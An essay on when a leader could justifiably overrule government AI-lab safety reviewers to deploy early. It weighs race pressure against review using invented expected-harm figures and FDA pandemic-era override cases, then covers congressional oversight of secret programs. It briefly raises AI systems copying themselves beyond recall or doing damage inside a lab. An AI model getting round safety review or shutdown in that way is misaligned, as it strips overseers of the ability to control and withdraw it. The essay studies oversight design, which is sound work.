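Deploying a system before it meets the reviewers' criteria can be the right decision, although people who expect a government AI lab to be reckless and people who expect it to be careful both treat early deployment as a failure. The criteria cover the risk of the system itself, but an elected leader is also responsible for what happens to the country during the wait. The leader could therefore have good reason to overrule a reviewer who has made no mistake.

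Few people argue this about safety reviewers directly. The officials and analysts who come closest are arguing against slowing down AI in general.

### The risk of not being first

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high," according to The Standard's *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. He said that coming second would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the United States deal with them. If he is right, a review can make the country less safe by delaying deployment, even if it makes the system safer.

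KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton had already rejected a pause in a CNBC interview, saying other countries were still developing the technology. In the same interview, he said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it once did with aviation (quoted in full in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). That precedent is awkward for him because in 1996, after a fatal crash, Congress took away the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation, which critics thought conflicted with its duty to keep flying safe.

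Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, told CNBC that "there is no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would carry on if the United States slowed down, MeriTalk reported. This gives a president reason to think that waiting does some harm, but not a way to judge how much. If a rival is three years behind, a four-month delay hardly matters, even though the rival keeps working. Kupor also said that companies must test their products before release and that the government should check their claims for itself, so he wasn't asking anyone to overrule reviewers.

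The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from a policy group that Eric Schmidt founded, recommends several simultaneous "moonshot" programs. One would put an AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that funded and distributed Covid-19 vaccines. The memo warns that small, scattered programs would let China take the lead over time. None of its recommendations deals with safety review.

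Warp Speed supports preparing early more than it supports overruling reviewers. The government paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, but the FDA still judged the results. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye also calls for copying the program, with the government setting benchmarks and tests as well as funding projects.

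A student debate at Harvard produced a blunter version of the argument. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, published in March 2026, describes one team's defense of the Trump administration's strategy, which includes a Pentagon memorandum with a 30-day deadline for deploying new models. The team argued that falling behind technologically is the greatest risk, that moving first is the best deterrent, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other team replied that winning a race isn't a strategy, and that AI could outgrow the institutions meant to govern it. The organizers assigned the sides, so the arguments may not reflect the students' own views.

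Some participants also objected that letting a company restrict how the military uses its AI gives "veto power to technocrats". A president could make the same objection to an unelected reviewer in a government lab. But that reviewer has no veto unless the law creates one, so the objection is stronger against a company.

People can worry about the dangers of delay without wanting a government lab. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that a moratorium on data centers would give rivals a dangerous advantage, and that handing control of AI to the government would also be dangerous.

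### What nine days cost in December 2020

The first Covid-19 vaccine is a good test of the argument because people were dying while regulators reviewed it. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied to the FDA on November 20, 2020, and said they could start distribution within hours of authorization (Pfizer, 2020). Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2 (BioNTech, 2020). The United States followed on December 11, after Bahrain, Canada, Saudi Arabia and Mexico, according to BioWorld.

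At 3,000 deaths a day, the epidemic killed 27,000 Americans in nine days. An earlier decision would have saved only a small fraction of them, because there was so little vaccine. Pfizer expected to make at most 50 million doses worldwide by the end of the year, and each person needed two.

A better estimate counts only the people who would have had their first dose nine days sooner. It depends on four assumptions, all of them round numbers:

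- 3 million people could have had a first dose at once, about the size of the first American shipment.
- Covid-19 was killing about 3,000 of 330 million Americans a day around the end of the year, when the lost protection would have taken effect.
- A third of those deaths were among 2 million residents of care homes.
- The vaccine prevented 95% of deaths, as it prevented 95% of illness in the trial.

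The last assumption is weaker than it looks. In the trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill, but the FDA classed only four of those cases as severe.

If the 3 million people had the same risk as the average American, the delay caused about 230 deaths (3 million × 3,000 ÷ 330 million × 9 days × 0.95). If they included all 2 million care-home residents, it caused about 8,600. The first shipments went to frontline health workers and other priority groups, according to BioPharm International's *First COVID-19 Vaccine Heads to US Patients* (2020). A reasonable middle estimate is about 2,300 deaths, assuming one dose in six went to a care-home resident.

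The true figure could be lower, because some of those doses may not have existed on December 2, and clinics may not have been ready. The UK government promised vaccine to only "tens of thousands of people" from the following week. The figure could be higher if clinics, rather than factories, limited the pace of later vaccinations, because the whole campaign would have started nine days sooner.

Nine more days of review could also have prevented harm. If there was a 1% chance that the reviewers would find a flaw that would otherwise kill one in every 1,000 people vaccinated, or 3,000 among 3 million, the review would have saved an expected 30 lives. That is far fewer than even the lowest estimate of lives lost by waiting. On these figures, Britain's earlier decision was the better one.

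A loss of public trust could reverse that result. The nine days included the advisory committee's public meeting, which ended in a 17–4 vote for the vaccine the day before the authorization (Mezher 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). If skipping the meeting had led 1% of 250 million adults to refuse the vaccine, and one in 1,000 of them had died as a result, 2,500 people would have died, slightly more than the middle estimate of lives saved. During the wait, the FDA also learned that two health workers in Britain had severe allergic reactions on the first day of vaccinations there, and the American authorization came with a warning about such reactions.

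Britain was faster mainly because it started earlier. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, had been conducting a rolling review of the data since October, according to the MHRA's *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine*. It also limited its authorization to a single batch and required approval for each later batch, as Mezher (2020) reported in *MHRA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine as FDA, EMA set more conservative timeline*. A leader who wanted to save those nine days could have asked the FDA in the summer to plan for a faster review, without having to overrule anyone in December.

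The emergency standard requires the FDA's reviewers to weigh a vaccine's benefits against its risks, comparing using the vaccine with not using it. It doesn't require them to consider whether a decision on December 2 would be better than one on December 11. The president could reasonably raise that question, though the White House's threat to the commissioner's job that month was a poor way to raise it. The trial had already met the two-month follow-up rule when Pfizer applied, so an order to authorize the vaccine on December 2 would have overridden the reviewers' timetable without being premature.

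### Comparing the two losses

The calculation follows the general rule that deployment is justified when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected loss that further review would prevent. For an AI system in a race, each expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

- Loss from waiting = the extra chance that a rival gets ahead because of the delay × the harm if it does.
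- Loss that review prevents = the chance that the system has a dangerous flaw × the chance that the tests find it × the harm the flaw would do before anyone withdrew the system.

Suppose reviewers at a government AI lab want four more months to test a system. The figures here are invented. The delay would raise the chance that China gets ahead by 2 percentage points, and falling behind would do 1,000 units of harm, so waiting adds 20 units of expected harm. The system has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and the tests would find half of such flaws. A flaw in the deployed system would do 3,000 units of harm if it ran its course, but the lab would notice and switch the system off after a tenth of that, or 300 units. The extra testing would therefore prevent 15 units of expected harm, less than the delay would add, so the president should deploy.

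| Change to the invented figures | Waiting costs | Review prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | Deploy |
| Delay raises China's chance by 1 point, not 2 | 10 | 15 | Wait |
| Chance of a flaw is 20%, not 10% | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| Tests find a fifth of flaws, not half | 20 | 6 | Deploy |
| Nobody can switch the system off | 20 | 150 | Wait |

Doubling or halving any one input has the same proportional effect, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. In the vaccine example, officials counted the deaths every day, but nobody can measure how much a four-month delay raises the chance that China gets ahead. Race framing inflates estimates of that increase. A president who puts it at 10 percentage points when it is really 1 will deploy too early even while following the rule correctly.

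The row about weaker tests has a perverse result. Worse tests make waiting for them less useful, so a lab that had neglected its safety research would have a better excuse to deploy. The analysis should instead count a delay long enough to develop tests that work. That delay would have greater downsides, but it would also prevent more harm.

### Failures that nobody can recall

The ability to withdraw a product changes the result more than anything else in the table. The FDA can revise or revoke an emergency authorization. Revoking a vaccine's authorization stops further doses, which limits the harm to people who have already had one.

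A company can do something similar with an AI system that runs only on its own computers, but not once someone has stolen the weights or the system has copied itself elsewhere. If the failure in the example were of that kind, early deployment would be justified only if the delay raised China's chance by more than 15 percentage points. Even if the lab could usually switch the system off, it should wait if more than about 13% of the harm would happen before it did so.

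Advocates of speed can reply that losing the race may be irreversible too. The winning-first team at Harvard argued that a decisive strategic advantage could matter so much that the United States shouldn't slow down. If falling behind would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, waiting would do 200 units of expected harm, and the president should deploy even though nobody could recall the system. The disagreement is then about whether waiting four months would decide the race, and people who believe in a permanent winner still have to show that it would.

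The case against delay is easier to make for some uses. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever first uses AI to find weaknesses in software has a "significant but perishable" advantage, because defenders can repair their systems before anyone attacks them. A lab could let a small team use a new system for those repairs while the wider tests continue, much as Britain authorized one batch at a time. This would bring some of the benefit and limit the harm from a flaw, although a system strong enough to find the weaknesses could also do damage inside the lab. Danzig also sees an advantage in planting hidden weaknesses in an opponent's software, but a lab couldn't easily undo a mistake there.

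The rule justifies an override only if the leader accepts the reviewers' estimates and weighs them against the harm of waiting. In the example where nobody can switch the system off, the president should wait if the reviewers put the chance of a flaw at 10%, and deploy if they put it at 1%. A president who wants to deploy can make the rule favor deployment by pressing the reviewers to lower their estimate, and outsiders could then not tell whether the harm of waiting had justified the decision.

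## What the White House asked of the FDA in 2020 and 2021, and what it got

Presidents Trump and Biden both wanted faster answers from the FDA than its scientists planned to give. Over 18 months this led to six disputes, two about treatments and four about vaccines. The White House got everything it wanted in some and almost nothing in others. Witnesses disagree about whether it asked for anything in the fifth, over the 2021 licence for Pfizer's vaccine.

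Most of the evidence comes from the House of Representatives, where each party investigated the other's president. In August 2022 the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published a report on the Trump White House's pressure on the FDA. The subcommittee's final report credits Biden's stewardship with helping the country out of the pandemic. The next House had a Republican majority and set up its own panel, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic. That panel's final report, *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), gives credit to Trump's Operation Warp Speed, according to KFF Health News' *House Covid Panel Releases Final Report Critical Of Pandemic Response*.

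Neither congressional majority had much reason to look for pressure from its own party's president. The emails, text messages and interviews they published are therefore better evidence than their conclusions. Some of the best-known details, including a threat to the commissioner's job, are based partly on press reports.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and within days he was promoting hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. On March 19, with FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn standing beside him, he said it "could be a game changer". Two days later he cited a French study of 36 patients and called on Twitter for doctors to start using the drug immediately. Television hosts also promoted it, and one of them, Mehmet Oz, wrote to Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator. She forwarded his emails to Hahn, including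 one on March 28 with the comment "We should talk". That day the FDA issued an emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, for some hospital patients.

Nobody outside the agency knows what the reviewers thought. Krause, who wasn't involved, points out that the authorization and its fact sheets cited no data. He searched internet archives for an FDA review and found none. The FDA may have done a review that he couldn't find, but it did cite its reviews when it authorized the Covid-19 vaccines. The official declaration that made the EUA possible came only the day before the EUA itself. Krause says the drug never had supporting evidence that an experienced regulator would find credible.

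The authorization lasted eleven weeks. In mid-April Hahn's principal deputy, Amy Abernethy, texted him about a study that suggested chloroquine might be unsafe. The FDA publicly warned of heart rhythm problems on April 24, and on June 15 it revoked the EUA, finding that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their benefits didn't outweigh their risks.

Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, then tried to get the authorization back with the help of Steven Hatfill, a volunteer medical adviser he had brought into the White House. Emails show that Hatfill wrote a new application and passed it to the Henry Ford Health System, a hospital group in Detroit, to submit as its own. He told a doctor there never to mention his name together with the White House. He also organized a petition and offered researchers millions of dollars in federal money for a favorable trial, though it seems nobody received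 any. In August he suggested that the attorney general investigate the government's panel on Covid-19 treatments, which he thought would "shut them up for a bit". Hatfill wrote that Navarro could then ask Hahn to restore the authorization, and that Hahn was "weak and will fold".

The FDA refused the application around August 10 despite pressure from Navarro, which Hahn later told investigators in a transcribed interview had probably been inappropriate. In September Hatfill wrote to Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, asking for Hahn to be fired, but Hahn kept his job. Senator Ron Johnson, who supported the campaign, had already met Meadows and told Hatfill and Navarro that it was failing because nobody in the administration except Trump, Meadows and Navarro wanted anything to do with the drug.

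Political appointees in the health department also looked for a way around the FDA. American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a different illness without the FDA's permission, and in July 2020 officials drafted a document explaining this to doctors. One adviser wanted to delete the word "serious" before "adverse events". Prescriptions had already risen by nearly 2,000% in March, so the president's praise had put the drug into far wider use than the EUA allowed.

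The FDA gave the White House what it wanted in March but refused in August, over the same drug. In March there was almost no evidence either way, and the legal test required only that the drug "may be effective". By August the FDA had trial results and its own published finding, and agreeing to the request would have meant contradicting both.

### Convalescent plasma before the convention

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. The FDA had wanted to test it against Covid-19 since March 2020, but Hahn said the agency struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomized trials. In April it instead started a program with the Mayo Clinic that gave plasma to patients and recorded their outcomes. The program didn't randomly assign some patients to go without plasma, so researchers had to compare patients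 whose plasma had many antibodies with those whose plasma had fewer.

The FDA was preparing to authorize plasma in about the second week of August. Then Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other officials objected that the evidence was too weak, and the FDA decided to collect more. The recorded objections came from another agency, while some FDA officials favored authorization.

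Hahn recalled Collins saying at a White House meeting that Trump had expressed dismay at these "roadblocks". According to press reports, Trump told Collins that his poll numbers were good but the doctors were killing him, and that he wanted the authorization by Friday, August 21, because the Republican convention began the following Monday. That Friday, Hahn's chief of staff texted a colleague that she would like to be able to tell Meadows it was done.

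The FDA missed the deadline. On Saturday Trump tweeted that the "deep state" at the agency was trying to delay vaccines and treatments until after the election, and tagged Hahn. Hahn phoned him that afternoon to say a decision was close or already made. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for vaccines and blood products, had expected the results of a new analysis on Sunday. He sent Hahn the main result on Saturday evening, and the FDA authorized plasma on Sunday morning.

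Marks reported a 35% improvement in survival after seven days for one group of patients given the antibody-rich plasma, compared with patients given weaker plasma. Those in the first group were under 80, were not on a ventilator, and had started treatment within three days of diagnosis. At a White House press conference that day, Hahn said that of 100 people sick with Covid-19, plasma would have saved 35.

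That was a serious error. If, hypothetically, 10 of every 100 patients given weak plasma died, a 35% cut in deaths would reduce that number to 6.5, so stronger plasma would save three or four people in 100. Trump and Alex Azar, the health secretary, also overstated the result. Hahn apologized on Twitter the next day without asking the administration's permission. The health department soon told the FDA to cancel its contract with the consultant who had advised him to apologize.

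The White House got its authorization two days late, but before the convention. The emails don't show that anyone changed Marks's analysis, and the FDA had planned an authorization before the president got angry, so this was a partial override. Trump's pressure probably shortened the extra study that the NIH scientists had asked for, and political appointees then helped present the authorization as a triumph. Later studies supported the scientists. Krause says any benefit is modest at best and limited to people treated very early, and the FDA has since restricted the treatment to patients with weakened immune systems.

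### The two-month rule

The dispute over the vaccine criteria began a few weeks later. The vaccines office wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up before it would consider an EUA. Hahn said the FDA had based the 60-day figure on published research and its own experience of when side effects appear. The FDA had told the manufacturers about the requirement over the summer, while they were setting up their final trials.

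The rule made a vaccine before the election on November 3 practically impossible. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the two months began after the second. Even if Pfizer could have applied and the FDA reviewed the data on election day, half of the participants would have needed their first dose by about August 14. Trump had told supporters that a vaccine might come before "a special date".

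The FDA sent its guidance to the health department and the White House in September. Text messages show that Hahn's chief of staff hoped to publish it on September 23, when Hahn was due to testify to the Senate. Instead Azar and two aides, none of them doctors, questioned its scientific basis in repeated meetings and calls. Meadows and other White House officials objected to the 60 days and asked for changes. On September 23 Trump told reporters that the guidance looked like a political move and that the White House might not approve it.

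Hahn refused to change the guidance. He said that news of any change would certainly get out and further reduce confidence in the vaccines. Marks sent Hahn the World Health Organization's proposed criteria, which asked for even more safety data. On September 29 Marks wrote that the uncertainty was causing more trouble than a decision either way would, and suggested deciding by the end of the day whether the guidance was dead.

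He had also found another way to publish the two-month rule. The FDA was preparing briefing papers for an October meeting of its vaccine advisory committee. An appendix to the draft that Marks sent Abernethy on September 29 summarized the agency's advice to manufacturers, including the rule in the same words as the blocked guidance. The FDA published the papers on October 6. Hahn warned the White House beforehand but didn't ask for permission. Later that day Meadows phoned to say that the White House had approved the formal guidance. Trump called the rule "another political hit job" that would make it harder to approve vaccines before the election.

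The White House had delayed the document by 13 days but hadn't changed the rule. The delay hardly mattered, because the companies already knew the rule and were following it. Nine vaccine makers had also publicly promised in September to apply only after a final-stage trial showed their vaccines were safe and effective.

This episode has the best evidence of an election motive, because Trump stated it himself. Hahn said Trump also wanted vaccines approved as quickly as possible to save lives, so the election may not have been his only motive.

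### Meadows's call on December 11

Pfizer applied for its EUA on November 20, after the election. Hahn told investigators Meadows had wanted the FDA to "shrink" the timeline as much as possible. On December 1 a Fox News reporter texted Hahn that, according to the White House, there had been a "vigorous discussion" about speeding up the decision. Meadows told Hahn this was made up.

The next day Hahn told Meadows that Britain was about to authorize the vaccine. Meadows ordered him and Marks to come to his office that day. The FDA still kept the advisory committee's meeting on December 10, and the committee voted for the vaccine. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorize it.

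Early on December 11 Trump tweeted that Hahn should get the vaccines out "NOW", and Meadows sent Hahn three texts asking him to call. Hahn said that when they spoke, Meadows insisted on an authorization as quickly as possible, then started to say something that Hahn thought might be about his job. Hahn asked what he meant, but Meadows hung up. According to press reports, Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA didn't authorize the vaccine by the end of the day. Hahn's account is consistent with those reports but doesn't confirm them. The FDA issued the authorization that evening.

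The threat came after the FDA had made its decision, so it could only have affected the hour or day of the announcement. But some officials may have concluded from the December episode that threats work, because the announcement came on the day Meadows reportedly demanded it.

### The Pfizer licence

In May 2021 Pfizer completed its application for a full licence. Millions of Americans had already received the vaccine under the EUA, but a licence would reassure people who didn't trust an emergency authorization. It would also make it much easier for states and employers to require vaccination, since many people doubted that requiring an unlicensed vaccine was legal.

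Krause was deputy to Marion Gruber, the director of the vaccines office, and he describes a deadline that kept moving.

| Target for a decision | Origin of the date | Time from application |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2022 | The FDA's normal schedule for its most urgent reviews | 245 days |
| Mid-October 2021 | Agreed by Gruber, Krause and Marks in June | About 150 days |
| September 15, 2021 | The vaccines office's offer in early July, after Marks asked for an earlier date | 122 days |
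| August 23, 2021 | The actual decision, after Marks took charge | 99 days |

Krause says that Marks at first accepted September 15, then asked for more detail. Gruber explained on July 15 that the application contained far more data than the EUA application had. Her office also had to assess new reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received this type of vaccine. The next day she sent a fuller timeline and noted that even September 15 left no time for the FDA to test the vaccine in its own laboratories, an optional step it often takes with new vaccines.

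Emails show that Marks told Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, that Gruber and Krause were "intransigent" about the date. By July 16 Woodcock was writing to Marks about what he would learn when he took over the review. At a meeting on July 19, Woodcock and Marks told Gruber and Krause that Marks would now lead it.

Krause concludes that someone outside the FDA wanted the licence sooner so that governments could require vaccination. He has no document showing this, but infers it from what Woodcock and Marks said at the meeting and what happened afterwards. The Defense Department and New York State announced vaccine mandates on the day of the licence. If the FDA had mainly wanted to reassure the public, he argues, it would have held an advisory committee meeting and promptly published a summary of its review. It held no committee meeting and published the summary eleven weeks later.

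Gruber's own record supports part of this. On July 21, 2021, two days after the meeting, she wrote to Woodcock and Marks that they had mentioned rising cases and had said that states couldn't require vaccination without a licence. She said in a later interview that mandates had never come up in any earlier vaccine licensing. Thomas Massie, the Republican chairman, read the interview aloud at the hearing in the House Judiciary Committee's *Follow the Science?* (2024). He drew a stronger conclusion than she did, that "politics overruled science" (quoted in Heartland Daily News, 2024).

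Woodcock denied this in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Interview of Janet Woodcock, M.D* (2024), saying that putting Marks in charge was her own idea, that nobody in government had pressed her, and that mandates played no part in her reasoning. She wasn't under oath, but lying to the investigators would still have been a crime. She said that Gruber was about to go abroad for a month for family matters, at the busiest stage of the review, and that the office had no detailed project plan. She also wanted more data scientists, and pediatric cardiologists to study the myocarditis cases. She said that Marks, an experienced regulator, had told her he could finish sooner, and that members of the public had written to her saying they would only take a licensed vaccine.

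Marks gave yet another account. He testified in February 2024 that there had been "an acknowledgment that an approval could allow vaccine mandates to occur", according to a letter to the FDA from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024). He said that Gruber and Krause had been worried about the workload. The subcommittee objected that they had also raised regulatory problems in their emails, particularly over the studies that Pfizer would have to do in children and adolescents because of myocarditis.

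Some of these differences can be settled. Marks admits that officials discussed mandates, and Gruber wrote it down at the time. But officials could have known that a licence would allow mandates without hurrying it for that purpose. Krause confirms that Gruber was away for part of the review, but her absence doesn't explain why Woodcock passed over him. Woodcock said that he wasn't a clinician, yet he is a doctor with board certification in internal medicine and infectious diseases. Her other reasons were better. Krause hadn't led this review, and someone had to manage the office's work on other vaccines.

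The most important disagreement, about the White House, remains unresolved. Woodcock confirmed that she had communicated with the White House about the application before the FDA approved it. When the investigators asked whether she had discussed the expected date, the health department's lawyer told her not to answer, citing the executive branch's interest in keeping such discussions confidential. This doesn't show that she discussed the date, but it leaves her denial as the only evidence against Krause's suspicion.

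Marks has also overruled reviewers without any known political pressure. Krause cites a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy that Marks approved against the judgment of the whole review team. That weakens the argument that only the White House could have caused Marks's impatience in 2021.

This was an override regardless of who wanted the speed, because a superior changed the reviewers' timetable and replaced their leader. It is less clear that anyone overrode their scientific judgment, since Krause doesn't claim that the vaccine failed the standard for a licence, and he and Gruber kept working on the review under Marks. Krause complains that the FDA hurried, and that its visible haste made some people trust the vaccine less.

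### Boosters before an application

On August 18, 2021, five days before the licence, Biden announced that boosters would be available from the week of September 20. Woodcock and other health officials signed a joint statement giving the same start date. The FDA hadn't yet received a booster application. The statement made the plan conditional on the FDA's independent evaluation, and Woodcock later called it "caveated". Krause thought a deadline one month away still put pressure on the reviewers, especially after what had happened to the licence review in July.

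Gruber submitted her resignation on August 27 and Krause his on August 30. On September 13, they and 16 other experts published an article in the Lancet, a medical journal, which reviewed 93 studies and argued that the general population didn't yet need boosters. Marks then removed Gruber from managing the advisory committee's September 17 meeting and invited Israeli researchers to present data that the vaccines office hadn't reviewed.

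The committee voted 16–2 that the evidence didn't support boosters for everyone aged 16 and over. It unanimously supported them for people aged 65 and over, and also favored including people with high exposure at work. The FDA followed this advice, authorizing boosters for older people and for younger adults at high risk. Biden said on September 24 that the government would probably "open this up anyway", and the FDA extended boosters to all adults in November. Woodcock said the FDA did this after more data had become available.

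Woodcock told investigators that the Lancet article argued against something that hadn't happened, because the first authorization didn't cover the general population. But the president had announced boosters for everyone over 16, and the first authorization was narrower because the committee rejected that plan. The reviewers got their way in September, but the president still got most of what he had announced, two months late.

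### What separated success from failure

Hydroxychloroquine produced one success and one failure, so the six disputes contain seven decisions.

| Decision | Result for the White House or FDA leaders | Criteria fixed beforehand? | Evidence at the time | Who controlled the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, March 2020 | Probably a full override, though no reviewer's opinion is public | No, only the legal test | Almost none | Political leaders |
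| Pfizer licence, August 2021 | Full override of timetable and leadership | Yes | Strong | The center director and acting commissioner |
| Convalescent plasma, August 2020 | Partial override | No, only the legal test | Weak, without a proper comparison group | The FDA, under a presidential deadline |
| Pfizer authorization, December 2020 | Partial at most, affecting the last hours | Yes | Strong | The FDA until the last day |
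| Boosters, September 2021 | Partial, with a narrower group at first | No precise threshold | Mixed | The president named a date before the FDA had an application |
| Hydroxychloroquine, August 2020 | Failure | The legal test, plus the FDA's own finding in June | Strong evidence against the drug | The FDA |
| Two-month rule, October 2020 | Failure, after a 13-day delay | Yes | Trials still running | The trials themselves |

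Political leaders got authorizations on weak evidence when the only criterion was the vague phrase "may be effective". They couldn't lower the evidence required for the vaccines, because the FDA had set a numerical threshold and told the companies, so people outside the government would have seen any change. The seven decisions fit this pattern, but they come from one agency and many involved the same people, so they can't prove a general rule.

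The White House succeeded most quickly with hydroxychloroquine, even though it had the weakest evidence, and failed with the same drug once the evidence was clearly against it. Reviewers found it easiest to refuse when they could point to a result, and hardest when nobody knew the answer. This is bad news for a government AI lab, whose reviewers may only be able to say that they haven't finished testing.

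Written criteria did not protect the timetable in July 2021. The reviewers had a clear standard, strong data and a schedule already far ahead of the normal one, but they still lost control of the review because their superiors decided who led it. Under the two-month rule, by contrast, officials could shorten the wait only by changing the rule openly. Most AI safety tests resemble the licence review because they depend on staff, computing power and someone's judgment of how much testing is enough, all of which a director can change without announcing a lower standard.

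People who expect a government lab to be cautious predict that reviewers with written criteria will hold out against public demands and that their superiors will back down. That happened in October 2020. The 2021 licence is evidence against this prediction, because the reviewers' own superiors, who were supposed to protect them from outside pressure, replaced the leader of the review.

The motives were mostly domestic. The convention and the election explain much of the pressure over plasma and the two-month rule, and Hatfill also wanted hydroxychloroquine back in use in time to cut cases before voting began. If the 2021 licence had a political motive, it was vaccine mandates. For boosters, the administration cited fading immunity and new variants. Almost all of this pressure was framed as a response to an emergency, or simply as what the president wanted.

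Rivalry with another country appears only once, in December 2020, when Britain authorized the vaccine first. Meadows summoned the FDA's leaders the same day, but the FDA still held its public meeting and took nine more days to authorize the vaccine. This is weak evidence about race framing because Britain is an ally, and its vaccinations did Americans no harm beyond embarrassing their government. No adviser could have told Trump that Britain would gain a lasting military advantage if the FDA took another week. The reporter's text about a "vigorous discussion" also suggests that the White House was already pressing for speed before the British news.

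## What restrained the White House then, and how much of it would survive secrecy

In 2020 the White House couldn't change the two-month rule without drug companies, reporters and foreign regulators noticing, and it needed millions of people to trust the vaccine afterwards. Far fewer people would be watching a secret government AI lab. Classified work has its own oversight, but it replaces only part of what protected the FDA.

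### What Congress learns about a secret program

The Pentagon runs its most sensitive work as special access programs. A security clearance isn't enough to learn about one of these programs; a person must also be on its short list of approved people. The public didn't learn that these "black programs" existed until the mid-1980s, according to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*. By 1989, members of Congress were proposing laws that would give them more information about the programs, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989). A secret AI lab under the Pentagon would probably be a special access program.

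Title 10 of the U.S. Code now requires the defense secretary to report to the defense committees on these programs by March 1 each year, including the total budget request. No program can start until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119* lists the defense committees as each chamber's Armed Services Committee, Appropriations Committee and Appropriations defense subcommittee. The secretary can leave out details if including them would harm national security, but must then give them, with the reason, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee, who make up at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress.

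The rules are looser at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code, its head can also waive the 30-day wait on national security grounds if the same senior members are notified. The Energy Department is a plausible home for an AI lab because it runs the Genesis Mission and owns some of the government's fastest supercomputers.

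None of these rules gives Congress a vote on what a program does. The 30-day wait applies to new programs, so it wouldn't delay an existing lab's next deployment. Members who objected could cut the lab's next budget or complain to the president in private. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members the White House had briefed on its warrantless surveillance program, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he couldn't properly evaluate the program because he couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy, and the surveillance continued.

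Congress also did little to shield the FDA from the White House. Senator Johnson lobbied the White House for hydroxychloroquine, and most investigations came late. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published its evidence in 2022, including emails about official business that Navarro and Hatfill had sent from private accounts. *GOP lawmakers prod FDA over internal scientific disputes resolution process* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reported that in January 2024 Republican committee leaders were still asking the FDA whether anyone had used that process during the 2021 booster argument. A late investigation can still restrain officials who expect one, but officials in a classified lab could expect their emails to stay secret for decades.

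### Rules and meetings that outsiders could see

The FDA's criteria were hard to change quietly because drug companies outside the government already had them. A classified lab could write down its criteria too, but everyone who had a copy would work for the director. The lab could partly imitate the FDA by giving the criteria to the defense committees along with its notice of the program and promising to report any change. The rules on special access programs don't require this. If the lab did it, a few members of Congress would know when a president loosened the criteria, though they couldn't tell the public.

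The advisory committee gave the FDA a public date that was hard to move. The FDA published the two-month rule in the papers for the committee's October 2020 meeting while the White House was blocking the formal guidance. A classified lab could also have an advisory committee, but its members would need clearances and its meetings would be closed.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a committee like this in 1949, made up of scientific advisers and led by Robert Oppenheimer. Weeks after the Soviet Union's first atomic test became known, the commission asked the committee whether to start a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee unanimously advised against it, and its report stayed secret until the 1970s. In January 1950 President Truman met three senior officials for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Soviets could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and went ahead.

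The scientists' advice was about whether to build a weapon and rested partly on moral grounds, so rejecting it wasn't overriding a safety review. But the case is a closer match for race framing than anything in the FDA record. An argument about a rival outweighed the advice of the government's best-qualified experts within minutes, and the public couldn't read that advice.

### A company that could decline to apply

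On September 8, 2020, nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to apply only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", the last and largest stage of testing. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis notes that only three companies had begun such a trial in the United States, so the promise constrained most of the nine very little at the time. It still mattered because a president who wanted a vaccine in October needed a company willing to apply. On October 16, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in an open letter that the company wouldn't have enough safety data to apply until the third week of November.

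A company that controls the timing can also use it for its own purposes. On November 9, 2020, six days after the election, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. Trump said the company had waited on purpose, while Bourla said he learned the results on November 8. The House Judiciary Committee looked into the claim and in May 2025 quoted a letter the drug maker GSK had sent in answer to its questions, according to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* (2025). In the letter, GSK said a human resources employee recalled Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer research leader who had moved to GSK, saying in November 2024 something like "it wasn't a coincidence, the timing of the vaccine". Dormitzer has said that he and his colleagues did everything they could to reach the FDA as soon as possible, and that any other reading of his remarks is wrong.

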